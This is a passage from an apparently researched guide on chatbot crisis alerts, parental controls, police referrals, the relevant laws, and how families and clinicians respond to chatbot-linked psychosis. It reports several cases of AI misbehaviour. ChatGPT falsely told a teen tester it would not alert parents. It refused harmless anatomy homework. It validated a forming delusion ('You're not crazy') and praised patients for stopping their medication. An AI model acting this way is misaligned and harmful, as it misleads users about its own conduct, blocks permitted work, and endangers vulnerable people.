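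### Whether people will confide less

Some people tell a chatbot things because they believe nobody else will hear them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She died by suicide before Trusted Contact existed. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and thought her job search explained it.

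Her case supports both sides. Her family might have learned from a notice what they couldn't see. But someone who is hiding suicidal thoughts from everyone may never name a contact, or may have named one already and then write more guardedly or switch to another chatbot. Nobody appears to have measured how often people do any of these things with Trusted Contact.

Because the feature is optional, only people who have signed up should have this reason to hold back. But many users may not know exactly who can read their chats. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. That programme is separate from safety review, but a frightened user may not distinguish between them.

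Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, offers help without involving a trusted contact. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* directs users to helplines and to Koko, a non-profit that helps people write an anonymous safety plan in about five minutes. Claude shares nothing with Koko. Users therefore have little reason to censor themselves, but no friend will find out that anything is wrong unless the user tells them.

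By early December 2026, no other major chatbot company appeared to offer adults a feature like Trusted Contact. Google seemed to be building self-harm alerts for Gemini, but *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes them as a feature for parents. If an adult switches from ChatGPT to another chatbot, their trusted contact therefore won't be alerted about conversations there and may never learn of the switch.

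### The first hour after a notice

Suppose Owen, the 21-year-old who talks to a chatbot all evening, uses ChatGPT and has named his cousin Sam as his trusted contact. His mother, Claire, might have hoped he would choose her, but Owen finds Sam easier to talk to. At 11.40 one night, a notification appears on Sam's phone.

**Sam should call straight away**, because the review may have taken an hour and he can't tell from the notice how Owen is. OpenAI suggests starting with a general question, such as how the person is feeling. But Owen already knows that Sam may have received a notice, so it is more honest to say, "I got a message from ChatGPT and I wanted to hear how you are."

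Sam should then ask Owen directly, "Are you having thoughts about ending your life?" OpenAI notes that research has found such questions don't increase suicidal thoughts. If Owen says yes, Sam should thank him for saying so and ask whether he is thinking of acting on these thoughts today or soon. Sam shouldn't argue, ask to see the chat or tell Owen how much his death would hurt the family.

**If Owen may be in immediate danger, Sam should call emergency services.** Signs of immediate danger include having a plan to harm himself or being unable to say he can stay safe. Sam should also try to keep Owen talking and get someone to him. If the danger is less immediate, they can contact a crisis line together. In the United States, Owen can call or text 988.

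**If Owen doesn't answer, Sam should try another way to reach him.** After a text and a second call, he can ring Claire, who is in the same house, and ask her to knock on Owen's door. He needs to tell her why, but he doesn't need to tell the rest of the family. If nobody can reach Owen and Sam thinks Owen's life is in danger, Sam should call emergency services without waiting for the hour to pass.

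The notice may be a mistake. If Owen laughs and says he was asking about a film, Sam can still ask the direct question once, listen to how he answers and arrange to speak the next day. If Owen admits he is miserable but doesn't want to talk, and Sam believes he is safe for now, Sam can offer to call in the morning or suggest that he talk to someone else he trusts.

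## Alerts sent to parents or the police

Owen chose his cousin Sam as the person to be told about a crisis. Teenagers have less choice, because chatbot companies may tell a parent. If a user of any age seems dangerous to other people, the company may report them to the police, and even an adult may have no choice about that.

### What ChatGPT tells a parent

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, according to its *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025). They cover users aged 13 to 17. Either the parent or the teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and the other has to accept. The parent can then set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and switch off features such as voice and memory.

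The parent can't read the teenager's conversations but may receive alerts about them. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check a serious self-harm concern before the company contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may list sources of support. It contains no transcript, and customer support won't supply one.

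On 13 July 2026, OpenAI added alerts for parents whose child's account it has banned for violent activity. It doesn't intend the alerts to cover fiction, gaming or general anger. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* reports that OpenAI developed the alerts with Moonshot, a firm that monitors and counters online violence. In September 2026, OpenAI also began sending alerts about disordered eating.

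None of these alerts covers delusion or dependence. If a 15-year-old talks until four every morning to a chatbot she believes is conscious, her parents will get no alert unless her chats also raise one of the listed concerns. Quiet hours might stop the late-night chats, though testers found that a teenager could get around them by changing the device's time zone.

A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. The parent is notified, but the alerts stop. The alerts therefore depend on the teenager's continued consent more than the name "parental controls" suggests, and a teenager who fears exposure can unlink just before they most need help. Their parents could treat the unlinking as a reason to ask how they are. The link also ends automatically when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older.

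Other companies have told parents about everyday use instead. In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email showing how long a teenager had spent on the service and with which characters, but not what they had discussed. Later that year, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. When Google opened its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 in 2025, it told parents it would notify them when their child first used it. Parents can turn Gemini off through Family Link, Google's service for managing children's accounts.

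A weekly total of time spent with each character is useless in an emergency, but it could reveal dependence, such as a son spending six hours a night with one character. ChatGPT's alerts are designed for emergencies instead. Even a list of the characters a boy talks to can reveal something private, such as his romantic interest in other boys.

### How the alerts perform in tests

Several groups have tested ChatGPT's alerts by posing as teenagers. Zhu evaluated them with a simulated teen account for the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*. She found delayed enforcement, exposure to risky content and problems establishing users' ages. In her published summary, she doesn't report how long the delays lasted or how many alerts failed to arrive.

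Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes the institute as calling the protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content". OpenAI has since joined the Family Online Safety Institute, which is relevant when weighing any later evaluation. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that the test, which took place in November 2025, can't show how the current version performs.

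Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Texas at Austin, tested a wider range of topics in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026). They had a language model write childlike messages in seven risk areas. People then typed the messages into a child's account and watched the linked parent's inbox. Conversations about physical harm triggered alerts most often, while those about pornography and some health questions occasionally did. Conversations about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware triggered none.

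OpenAI hadn't promised alerts about fraud, so the lack of alerts wasn't necessarily a malfunction. But parents would be wrong to assume that the system covers every danger. ChatGPT also refused some harmless homework questions, such as ones about anatomy, without telling the parent. One limit of the study is that real children may write quite differently from a language model. Another is that one of the researchers lists a contact address at Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI.

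The most detailed tests come from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Its first round found that alerts about suicide or self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late (Common Sense Media, 2025). Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes a second round, which its Youth AI Safety Institute ran between July and September 2026.

The testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four teenagers in crisis and held conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Each conversation contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alerts arrived.

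Two older tests ran for weeks and did produce alerts. In one, the testers sent 990 messages from a 13-year-old's account. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them called for a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first such message. On a second account, 251 of 450 messages called for a crisis resource, and the parent again received two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those topics. None of the alerts included the time of the conversation.

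Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious a single message is. That is possible, but all four alerts came from two accounts. The new accounts were also on the free version of ChatGPT, while the first of the older accounts, and at least one that produced alerts in the later round, were paid. OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. Some of the new accounts hadn't been linked that long, but others had and still produced no alerts, so the waiting period can't explain every failure.

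The absence of an alert doesn't mean that a child is safe. ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact their parents, even though alerts were switched on. A teenager who relied on that answer might disclose something they would otherwise have kept private.

These testers also have financial interests. Common Sense Media states that makers of some of the products it evaluates help fund the institute, which keeps editorial control. It still rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s, so the funding doesn't appear to have secured a favorable review. BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* reports that several weeks of messages from a fake 13-year-old's account produced no alerts, but BrightCanary sells parental monitoring and benefits when parents distrust OpenAI's version.

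OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing its own figures. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took and how often the system missed a case. When Common Sense Media tested mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes, much faster than OpenAI's alerts. Those apps serve far fewer people, which makes fast human review easier.

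### Why parents may know more than partners

A wife has no claim to alerts about her husband unless he agrees to them. The parents of a 13-year-old have a stronger claim because they are legally responsible for him and he is less able to judge long-term risks. Mill excluded children from his principle of liberty for a similar reason.

In "The Child's Right to an Open Future," Joel Feinberg later argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until the child is old enough to use them. On this view, an alert about suicide can protect the freedom of the adult the teenager would become. This doesn't mean parents may know everything. A boy's crush or his doubts about the family's religion don't threaten his future, and learning to keep some thoughts private is part of growing up.

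**Parents' authority should shrink as a child matures.** In the *Gillick* case of 1985, Britain's highest court held that a child under 16 could consent to medical treatment if she understood it well enough. Families could apply the same idea to chatbots, with firm rules at 13 and mostly voluntary ones at 17. ChatGPT does little to help with this, as Common Sense Media's testers detected no meaningful difference in how it treated a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old.

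**Alerting a parent can endanger a teenager if that parent is abusive.** Common Sense Media's testers invented Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old living with an abusive father. She told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. No alert came, but a working system could have sent one to him. Each teenager can link to only one parent, so a girl in Amara's position could choose a safer parent if she had one, but a controlling father could insist that she choose him.

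OpenAI's help page doesn't mention an exception for abusive parents. Reviewers who can see that a child is afraid of the linked parent should be able to withhold the alert and involve a child protection service instead. That would take more time and local knowledge than sending a standard message, and reviewers would sometimes believe a false claim of abuse from a teenager who was angry about being grounded.

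**An alert can also expose a teenager's sexuality.** A mother who learns that her son is harming himself will ask why, and if he is gay and his family is hostile, he may have to lie or come out before he is ready. This can happen even though OpenAI doesn't list sexuality as a reason for contacting parents and its alerts leave out the conversation. Ersoz and colleagues also received alerts about pornography, which suggests that some sexual conversations can trigger alerts even though OpenAI's current list doesn't include them.

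**Teenagers can switch to an account without alerts.** Consumer Reports notes that they can open a second ChatGPT account or use the service without logging in. They can also lie about their age. OpenAI tries to identify under-18s from how they use ChatGPT, but Common Sense Media's testers sent about 1,000 messages over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds without triggering the teen version. In those messages, they discussed middle school and gave their age as 13. Teenagers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to switch, though nobody appears to have measured how many do so because of the alerts.

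For most families, linking accounts openly is still a reasonable precaution and intrudes much less than secretly reading a teenager's chats. A parent and teenager can go through the list of triggers together and agree on what will happen after an alert. A father might promise to ask how his daughter is before doing anything else, and not to take her phone as a punishment. If he breaks that promise after the first alert, she will probably unlink the account.

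### When companies contact the police

Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that OpenAI may refer threats against other people to the police but doesn't refer suicidal users, whom ChatGPT directs to professional help. The policy on suicidal users may differ for teenagers. When OpenAI launched parental controls, it was still working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in immediate danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

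OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the test for a police referral as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Software flags conversations, and trained staff read them in context. They send the most serious cases for deeper investigation, sometimes with advice from mental health experts. A user doesn't have to name a target, a weapon and a date to meet the test, because someone who leaves out some of these details can still be dangerous.

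OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it didn't say how many led to charges or were mistakes. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing those figures.

In one case, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) describes his plan to wait with flowers in the car park of her gym and, if she refused to take him back, shoot her and then himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the messages to the local sheriff. Deputies checked that the woman was safe, and she gave them screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her.

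*佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty in August 2026 to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had owned no guns, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). That leaves it unclear whether he would have attacked her, but the referral is easy to defend because he had described a detailed plan against a particular woman, and the messages on her phone supported what he had told the chatbot.

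Rijo describes a more troubling case in Brazil, where a 36-year-old farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI's information reached the Brazilian authorities through the FBI, and the man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag. He denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

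The Florida deputies also received only the user's side. Half a conversation can mislead investigators, because the user might have written a violent sentence in answer to a question about a novel, or after an hour of encouragement from the chatbot. That encouragement doesn't excuse a real threat, but police need to see it to judge what the person meant. A company that sends a user's messages to the police should include the chatbot's replies.

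Anthropic also alerted police to a Claude conversation in which a woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her at home, according to Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026). TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026) reports that she had been using the chatbot as a diary. A diary can contain real plans as well as things the writer would never do.

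In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) criticises Anthropic for making two police referrals within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either. One concerned a user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Anthropic may have been right to report that threat, but a public standard is especially important when a company is judging a danger to its own leader.

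Companies also face criticism when they stay silent. Before a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI had banned the suspect's account without telling the authorities. It said the account hadn't shown credible or imminent planning. Canadian officials summoned the company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. But if companies reported every worrying conversation their reviewers saw, they would send police to many people who would never hurt anyone.

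American law leaves much of the decision about sending alerts to the companies. 虎嗅网 explains that the Stored Communications Act permits them to disclose messages voluntarily in an emergency but sets no detailed safety standard. The article compares them with therapists after *Tarasoff*, a 1970s Californian case that established a duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. A therapist can question the patient and knows something of their history, while a company's reviewer usually has only the text. Users who fear a report may also hide the thoughts that most need attention.

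### When officers reach someone in crisis

Officers sent because of a chat may know very little about the user, who could be psychotic, drunk or writing fiction. The address could also be out of date. If someone already believes that government agencies are watching, as ChatGPT told Allan Brooks they were, officers at the door will seem to confirm it. The person may run, hide or pick up something to defend themselves.

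Police visits can be fatal, particularly where officers carry guns. The Washington Post's count of fatal police shootings in the United States, which began in 2015, recorded signs of mental illness in roughly a fifth of cases. The count doesn't show how risky any single visit is, because it leaves out visits that ended safely. Even a peaceful visit can leave the user with a police record or frighten them away from asking for help again.

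These dangers support OpenAI's policy of not sending police to adults merely because they have written about suicide. A drawback is that a user who has named no trusted contact may get only a helpline number. The case for alerting the police is stronger when a user poses a credible threat to someone else, because the potential victim hasn't agreed to bear the risk and may not know about it. When the company reports such a threat, it should also tell police about any sign of psychosis or suicidal thinking, so that they can send someone trained to deal with it.

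### Samaritans Radar

Some relatives might prefer that a company alert them rather than the police, even without the adult user's consent. Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, tried something close to this with Twitter when it launched an app called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014.

Anyone with a Twitter account could sign up for the app, which then scanned the public tweets of everyone they followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "tired of being alone". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and suggestions for offering support. The people whose tweets were scanned weren't asked for permission, and the app didn't tell them when it flagged a tweet.

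Samaritans pointed out that the tweets were already public and that friends could easily miss a cry for help in a busy feed. Critics, many of whom had experienced mental illness, replied that a stalker or bully could use the app to learn when a target was most vulnerable. Some said they would stop tweeting about how they felt. Others argued that the charity was processing sensitive information about people's health without consent, which raised problems under data protection law.

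At first, people couldn't opt out of the app. Samaritans allowed it after the protests, but people still had to know the app existed to opt out. The charity suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after launching it, and closed it for good the following March. It was live too briefly for anyone to establish whether it prevented a suicide.

The app's worst fault was that people could sign themselves up to receive alerts about someone else. A violent former husband could subscribe as easily as a loving sister, and no one reviewed the alerts before the software emailed them. An app that let relatives subscribe to alerts about an adult's chatbot use would have the same fault, and it would draw on private chats rather than public tweets. Limiting it to spouses wouldn't fix this, because controlling spouses would be among the first to sign up.

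Better software wouldn't solve the problem either, because even a perfectly accurate alert about a woman's despair would be dangerous if it reached a man who was stalking her. The app relied on phrases, so it could mistake a joke or a song lyric for despair. Today's language models can take in much more context, although Northeastern Global News quotes a researcher who doubts that they can detect risk "beyond limited keywords".

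### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. It defines them as systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and it excludes customer service bots. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring the user to a crisis service.

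When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue.

New York's law is similar, but its reminders go to users of any age. In December 2025, China published for comment a draft regulation that went much further.

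| Rule | If a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Tools for parents | Telling a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Refer the user to a crisis service | None required | Not required |
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Refer the user to a crisis service | None required | Not required |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Have a person take over the conversation if the user explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm | Guardian consent, time limits, risk alerts and summaries of use | Contact a guardian or emergency contact |

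The Chinese rules are a draft and may change, so anyone relying on them should check the final text. Several other American states have their own chatbot laws. Italy requires parental consent before a child under 14 uses AI, according to *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* (Jackson, 2025). Parents can use such a rule to keep a child off a service, but not to learn about a later crisis.

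A legal duty to refer users to help also doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will do so. Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT 201 messages that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource, both before and after its teen version launched. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The share that offered any resource, including a doctor or therapist, fell from 77% to 74%, although more replies encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult. The messages covered conditions from eating disorders to mania, so leaving out a hotline didn't always mean that ChatGPT had overlooked a suicide risk.

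If companies had to contact someone, as the Chinese draft would require, alerts could help users who would never name a trusted contact themselves. But companies would have to collect contact details for relatives or friends, some of whom may be the cause of the user's distress. Like other alerts, these might also lead some people to confide less. Lawmakers would have a stronger case for accepting these drawbacks if alerts were reliable. For now, they could require companies to publish how often alerts are late, missed or wrong, which would help parents without exposing any user.

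## Bringing in clinicians and emergency services

Alerts from chatbot companies may arrive late or not at all, so someone at home usually has to decide when to call a professional. They don't first have to work out whether the chatbot caused the problem, a question psychiatrists dispute, because a doctor can treat mania or sleeplessness either way.

### Whom to call, and how soon

| What the relative sees | Where to start | How soon |
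|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, with the rest of life intact | Nobody, unless the person wants help | No hurry |
| Dependence | Family doctor or therapist | Within weeks |
| A fixed false belief, but the person is safe, eating and sleeping | Family doctor or early psychosis service | Within days |
| A fixed false belief, with sleep, spending or suspicion quickly getting worse | Crisis line or mobile crisis team | The same day |
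| An emergency, such as a suicide plan, confusion or days with almost no sleep | Emergency department or ambulance | Now |
| A weapon, or violence that nobody else can safely stop | Police | Now |

Except in an emergency, relatives should first contact the person's psychiatrist or mental health team. If the person has neither, a family doctor is a good choice for anything that can wait a few days, because new delusions can have a physical cause, such as an infection or a drug. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) mentions an earlier patient who became psychotic after taking bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion. A therapist can help with the loneliness or anxiety behind dependence, but most can't order blood tests or prescribe.

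Early psychosis services treat people in their first episode, usually with medication, talking therapy, family support and help with work or study. Many accept calls from relatives. Crisis lines also advise worried relatives, as Michigan Medicine notes of 988 in the United States. In England, callers to NHS 111 can choose a mental health option. Either line may be able to arrange for clinicians from a mobile crisis team to assess the person at home, but not every area has a team.

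The emergency department is the right place for someone who has overdosed, become suddenly confused or abruptly stopped taking insulin. Police are the last resort because a visit from officers can frighten someone who is already suspicious, and can occasionally be fatal. A relative who has to call them should say that the person is ill, whether there are weapons in the house and what the person is afraid of.

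Most people will need some persuading to see a doctor. In *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (Hastings, 2025), the psychologist Michelle West suggests presenting help as ordinary, for example by mentioning one's own therapy. It may also be easier to suggest help with sleep than with a belief. Shah and Morrin describe a patient who thought his brain had been perfected but accepted that he had insomnia.

### What to write down

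A doctor may have only a few minutes with someone who seems calm and insists that nothing is wrong. A dated account from a relative can show what has changed. It should cover:

- hours of sleep, and whether the person feels tired
- prescribed medicines, including missed doses and stimulants
- alcohol, other drugs, caffeine and supplements
- unusual spending
- threats, weapons and any talk of suicide
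- earlier episodes, and mental illness in the family

The account should say what the relative saw and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. Ruth, whose husband, Daniel, believes he and a chatbot have found a new source of energy, might write:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Started sleeping about four hours a night; on the laptop until 3 a.m. |
| 10 March | Stopped answering his manager |
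| 14 March | Emailed two government agencies about the device |
| 18 March | Spent £1,900 on equipment; taking caffeine tablets every afternoon |
| 23 March | Slept two hours and said he had never felt better |

She would add that he takes no prescribed medicines, has made no threats and has an aunt with bipolar disorder. Details of the chatbot use also help. In *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tell clinicians that writing only "uses ChatGPT" in a note helps little. A better note records how long the person uses it, what for and what has changed as a result.

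Transcripts can also help, but relatives should generally bring only what the person has agreed to share. Shah and Morrin's patient gave them a conversation that ran from his drug use to his time in the emergency department, so they could see that ChatGPT had discouraged him from taking the medicine the hospital prescribed. If Daniel refuses to share his chats, Ruth can still describe what he has read aloud to her.

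### What families and clinicians may tell each other

Relatives can tell a doctor what they have seen, although they often hear that the doctor can't talk to them because of confidentiality. Confidentiality limits what the doctor may tell them.

In the United States, the main rules come from HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Sharing Information Related to Mental Health*, guidance from the federal health department (HHS), explains that nothing in HIPAA stops clinicians from listening to relatives. The Treatment Advocacy Center (2023), which campaigns for the treatment of severe mental illness, advises relatives to respond to a provider who cites the law by calmly explaining that they are offering information, not asking for it.

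The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, tells them in *Confidentiality* not to use confidentiality as a reason to refuse to hear a relative's concerns. Doctors should, however, consider whether the patient would see listening as a breach of trust, especially if the patient has asked them not to listen to that relative.

| Question | United States | United Kingdom |
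|---|---|---|
| Could the patient learn what a relative said? | Yes, but a provider may withhold information given in confidence if it would identify the relative | Yes; the doctor may need to tell the patient, for example if the information affects treatment |
| What may a clinician tell relatives if the patient has capacity and objects? | Only what is needed to reduce a serious and imminent threat to the patient or others | Generally nothing, unless other people risk death or serious harm |
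| What if the patient can't make that decision? | Information relevant to the relative's role in the patient's care, if sharing it is in the patient's best interests | Relevant information, if sharing it is of overall benefit to the patient |

The American rules permit these disclosures but don't require them, and state law may be stricter. A relative who would be in danger if the patient learned about the call should therefore say so before giving any details, and ask what the clinician can keep private.

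A doctor who can't discuss the patient can still answer general questions. Ruth might ask what someone should do if a family member sleeps two hours a night and feels wonderful. A vague reply wouldn't be a sign that Daniel is well, because the GMC warns doctors against accidentally confirming or denying a relative's impressions.

These rules are a reasonable compromise. If doctors told families everything, some patients would stop confiding in them, and a controlling husband could use his wife's appointments to monitor her. But a doctor who refuses to listen to the family doesn't protect the patient's privacy, and may miss the only reliable account of the past month.

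### What clinicians know about chatbots

Many therapists already see patients who use chatbots. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% of the more than 1,200 psychologists in an American Psychological Association survey had patients who used AI. In the same survey, 36% of psychologists said their patients were developing some dependency on a chatbot, and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. These figures don't measure how many patients were affected.

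Clinicians are much less familiar with severe cases. When Michigan Medicine's head of psychiatry gave his advice on the subject, he had decades of experience with psychosis but hadn't yet treated anyone whose episode was triggered by a chatbot, though he had started asking his patients about chatbots. A relative may therefore know more than the doctor about what a long exchange with a chatbot is like, but much less about mania.

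Several groups now advise clinicians to ask patients about their AI use. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend taking a "technological history" from patients with new psychosis. InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* reports that an article in JAMA Psychiatry calls these conversations essential, and that Shaddy Saba, who co-wrote it, compares them to asking about alcohol or drugs without judging the patient.

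Hudon and colleagues offer the most detailed set of questions, covering how and why the patient uses AI, how attached they are to it, whether it has affected their beliefs or safety, and how it affects their daily life. One example is "What is it like when you are unable to use AI?" Another is about the part AI has played in decisions about medication. That question matters because Emily Hemendinger, a therapist who also spoke to Hastings, has seen replies in which ChatGPT congratulated patients for deciding to stop their medication.

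Hudon and colleagues based the questions on their reading of the literature and their clinical judgement. They say the questions are not a screening test and can't measure suicide risk. *The Parallel Consultation* found no validated questions for finding out whether patients had consulted AI before seeking care. If a clinician doesn't ask about the chatbot, the patient or a relative can mention it.

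### A woman looking for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o. She asked it everyday questions, but also whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night giving it details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy".

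ChatGPT warned her that it couldn't replace her brother and that nobody could download his full consciousness. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more certain, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

Several hours later, she was in a psychiatric hospital. She was agitated, talking fast and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors paused the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and gave her antipsychotic medication. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

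Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, which she named Alfred after Batman's butler. Three months later, after losing sleep while traveling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She recovered in hospital within three days and planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

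The transcripts show that the chatbot encouraged a delusion as it formed, in someone with no history of psychosis, and they are stronger evidence than a patient's memory of what a chatbot said. But they can't show that she would have stayed well without the chatbot. Lack of sleep, a stimulant, an antidepressant, grief and what she called a tendency towards "magical thinking" could each have contributed. Pierre and colleagues note that her second episode developed largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which suggests the chatbot may have mattered less than it first appeared. A neuropsychiatrist who wasn't involved in her care told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

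Her stimulant's role is also uncertain. *Amphetamine-type stimulants in young adults with ADHD* cites a study of 221,846 people aged 13 to 25 in which new psychosis was 65% more common among those starting amphetamine than among those starting methylphenidate. She was taking methylphenidate, but a comparison between two stimulants can't show that either is harmless. Stimulants may also raise the risk by disturbing sleep.

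Drugs aren't always involved. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer with a first episode of psychosis and no psychiatric history or substance misuse. She too had insomnia, and Shah and Morrin's patient had slept about five hours in six nights. Three cases can't establish a pattern, and sleeplessness can be a symptom of an episode as well as a cause. Either way, relatives can notice it and doctors can treat it.

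### Whether early treatment helps

Michigan Medicine says that people who get specialised care soon after psychosis begins have a better chance of doing well. This is particularly relevant to chatbot users because first episodes were significantly more common in the Vanderbilt records among patients with AI-associated psychosis than among other psychotic patients whose notes mentioned AI.

Nobody can ethically assign patients to wait for treatment, so the evidence on early treatment is indirect. People who get help early may also have illnesses that start suddenly, which families notice sooner and which tend to have a better outlook. The Scandinavian TIPS project partly avoided this problem by comparing whole districts. In some, it used public information campaigns and mobile teams to find people with psychosis sooner. The typical delay before treatment was 5 weeks in those districts and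 16 weeks in the others. Ten years later, about 31% of patients from the early-detection districts had recovered, compared with 15% from the other districts, though many patients had dropped out of the study.

The type of care matters too. In the American RAISE trial, 404 people with early psychosis attended clinics that offered either a coordinated early psychosis programme or usual care. Over two years, those in the programme stayed in treatment longer and had a better quality of life, and the benefit was greater for people who had been ill for less time. In a similar Danish trial, most of the benefits had faded by five years. None of these studies concerned chatbot users, but they are a good reason to ring an early psychosis service this week instead of waiting to see whether the belief passes.

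### When doctors can detain someone

The rules on treating people against their will vary from place to place. In England and Wales, Section 2 of the Mental Health Act 1983 allows a hospital to detain someone for up to 28 days for assessment, and treatment can begin during that time. Two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a social worker, must agree. The person must have a mental disorder serious enough to warrant detention in hospital, and detention must be justified for their own health or safety or to protect others.

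The Mental Health Act 2025 will narrow this test. Weatherill, Kingston and Eastwood-Jackson (2025), in *Spotlight on upcoming Mental Health Act changes*, explain that the new wording requires a risk of serious harm, but suspect that most people doctors detain now would meet it anyway. They don't expect the changes to begin taking effect until 2028 or 2029. According to Hempsons' *The Mental Health Act 2025*, the power to detain still comes from the 1983 Act.

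In California, police and authorised clinicians can hold someone for up to 72 hours if, because of a mental disorder, the person appears to be a danger to themselves or others, or "gravely disabled". Grave disability used to mean being unable to provide one's own food, clothing or shelter. Disability Rights California's *SB 43 and CARE Court* explains that a newer law added personal safety and necessary medical care to that list, and made severe substance use disorder a possible ground. All counties had to apply the law by January 2026.

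**An odd belief alone doesn't meet either test.** Marcus believes that a spirit speaks to him through a chatbot, but he eats, sleeps and threatens nobody. The widower with a chatbot girlfriend has no apparent disorder. California's courts stopped parents from using conservatorships against adults whose religion alarmed them, and the same reasoning applies to someone whose beliefs come from a chatbot.

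The woman who stopped taking her medicine might meet the test, depending on her reasons. If the medicine was insulin and she stopped because of a delusion that it was suppressing her gift, she might be unable to provide for her necessary medical care. If she knowingly refused it because of side effects, the choice would generally be hers.

The English test is wider in one respect, because a risk to the person's own health can be enough. Someone with severe psychosis could meet it without threatening anyone. Relatives can also ask the local authority to consider an assessment. If the request comes from the person's nearest relative, as the Act defines it, the authority must arrange for a professional to consider one and give written reasons if that professional decides against detention.

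### How detention can help or harm

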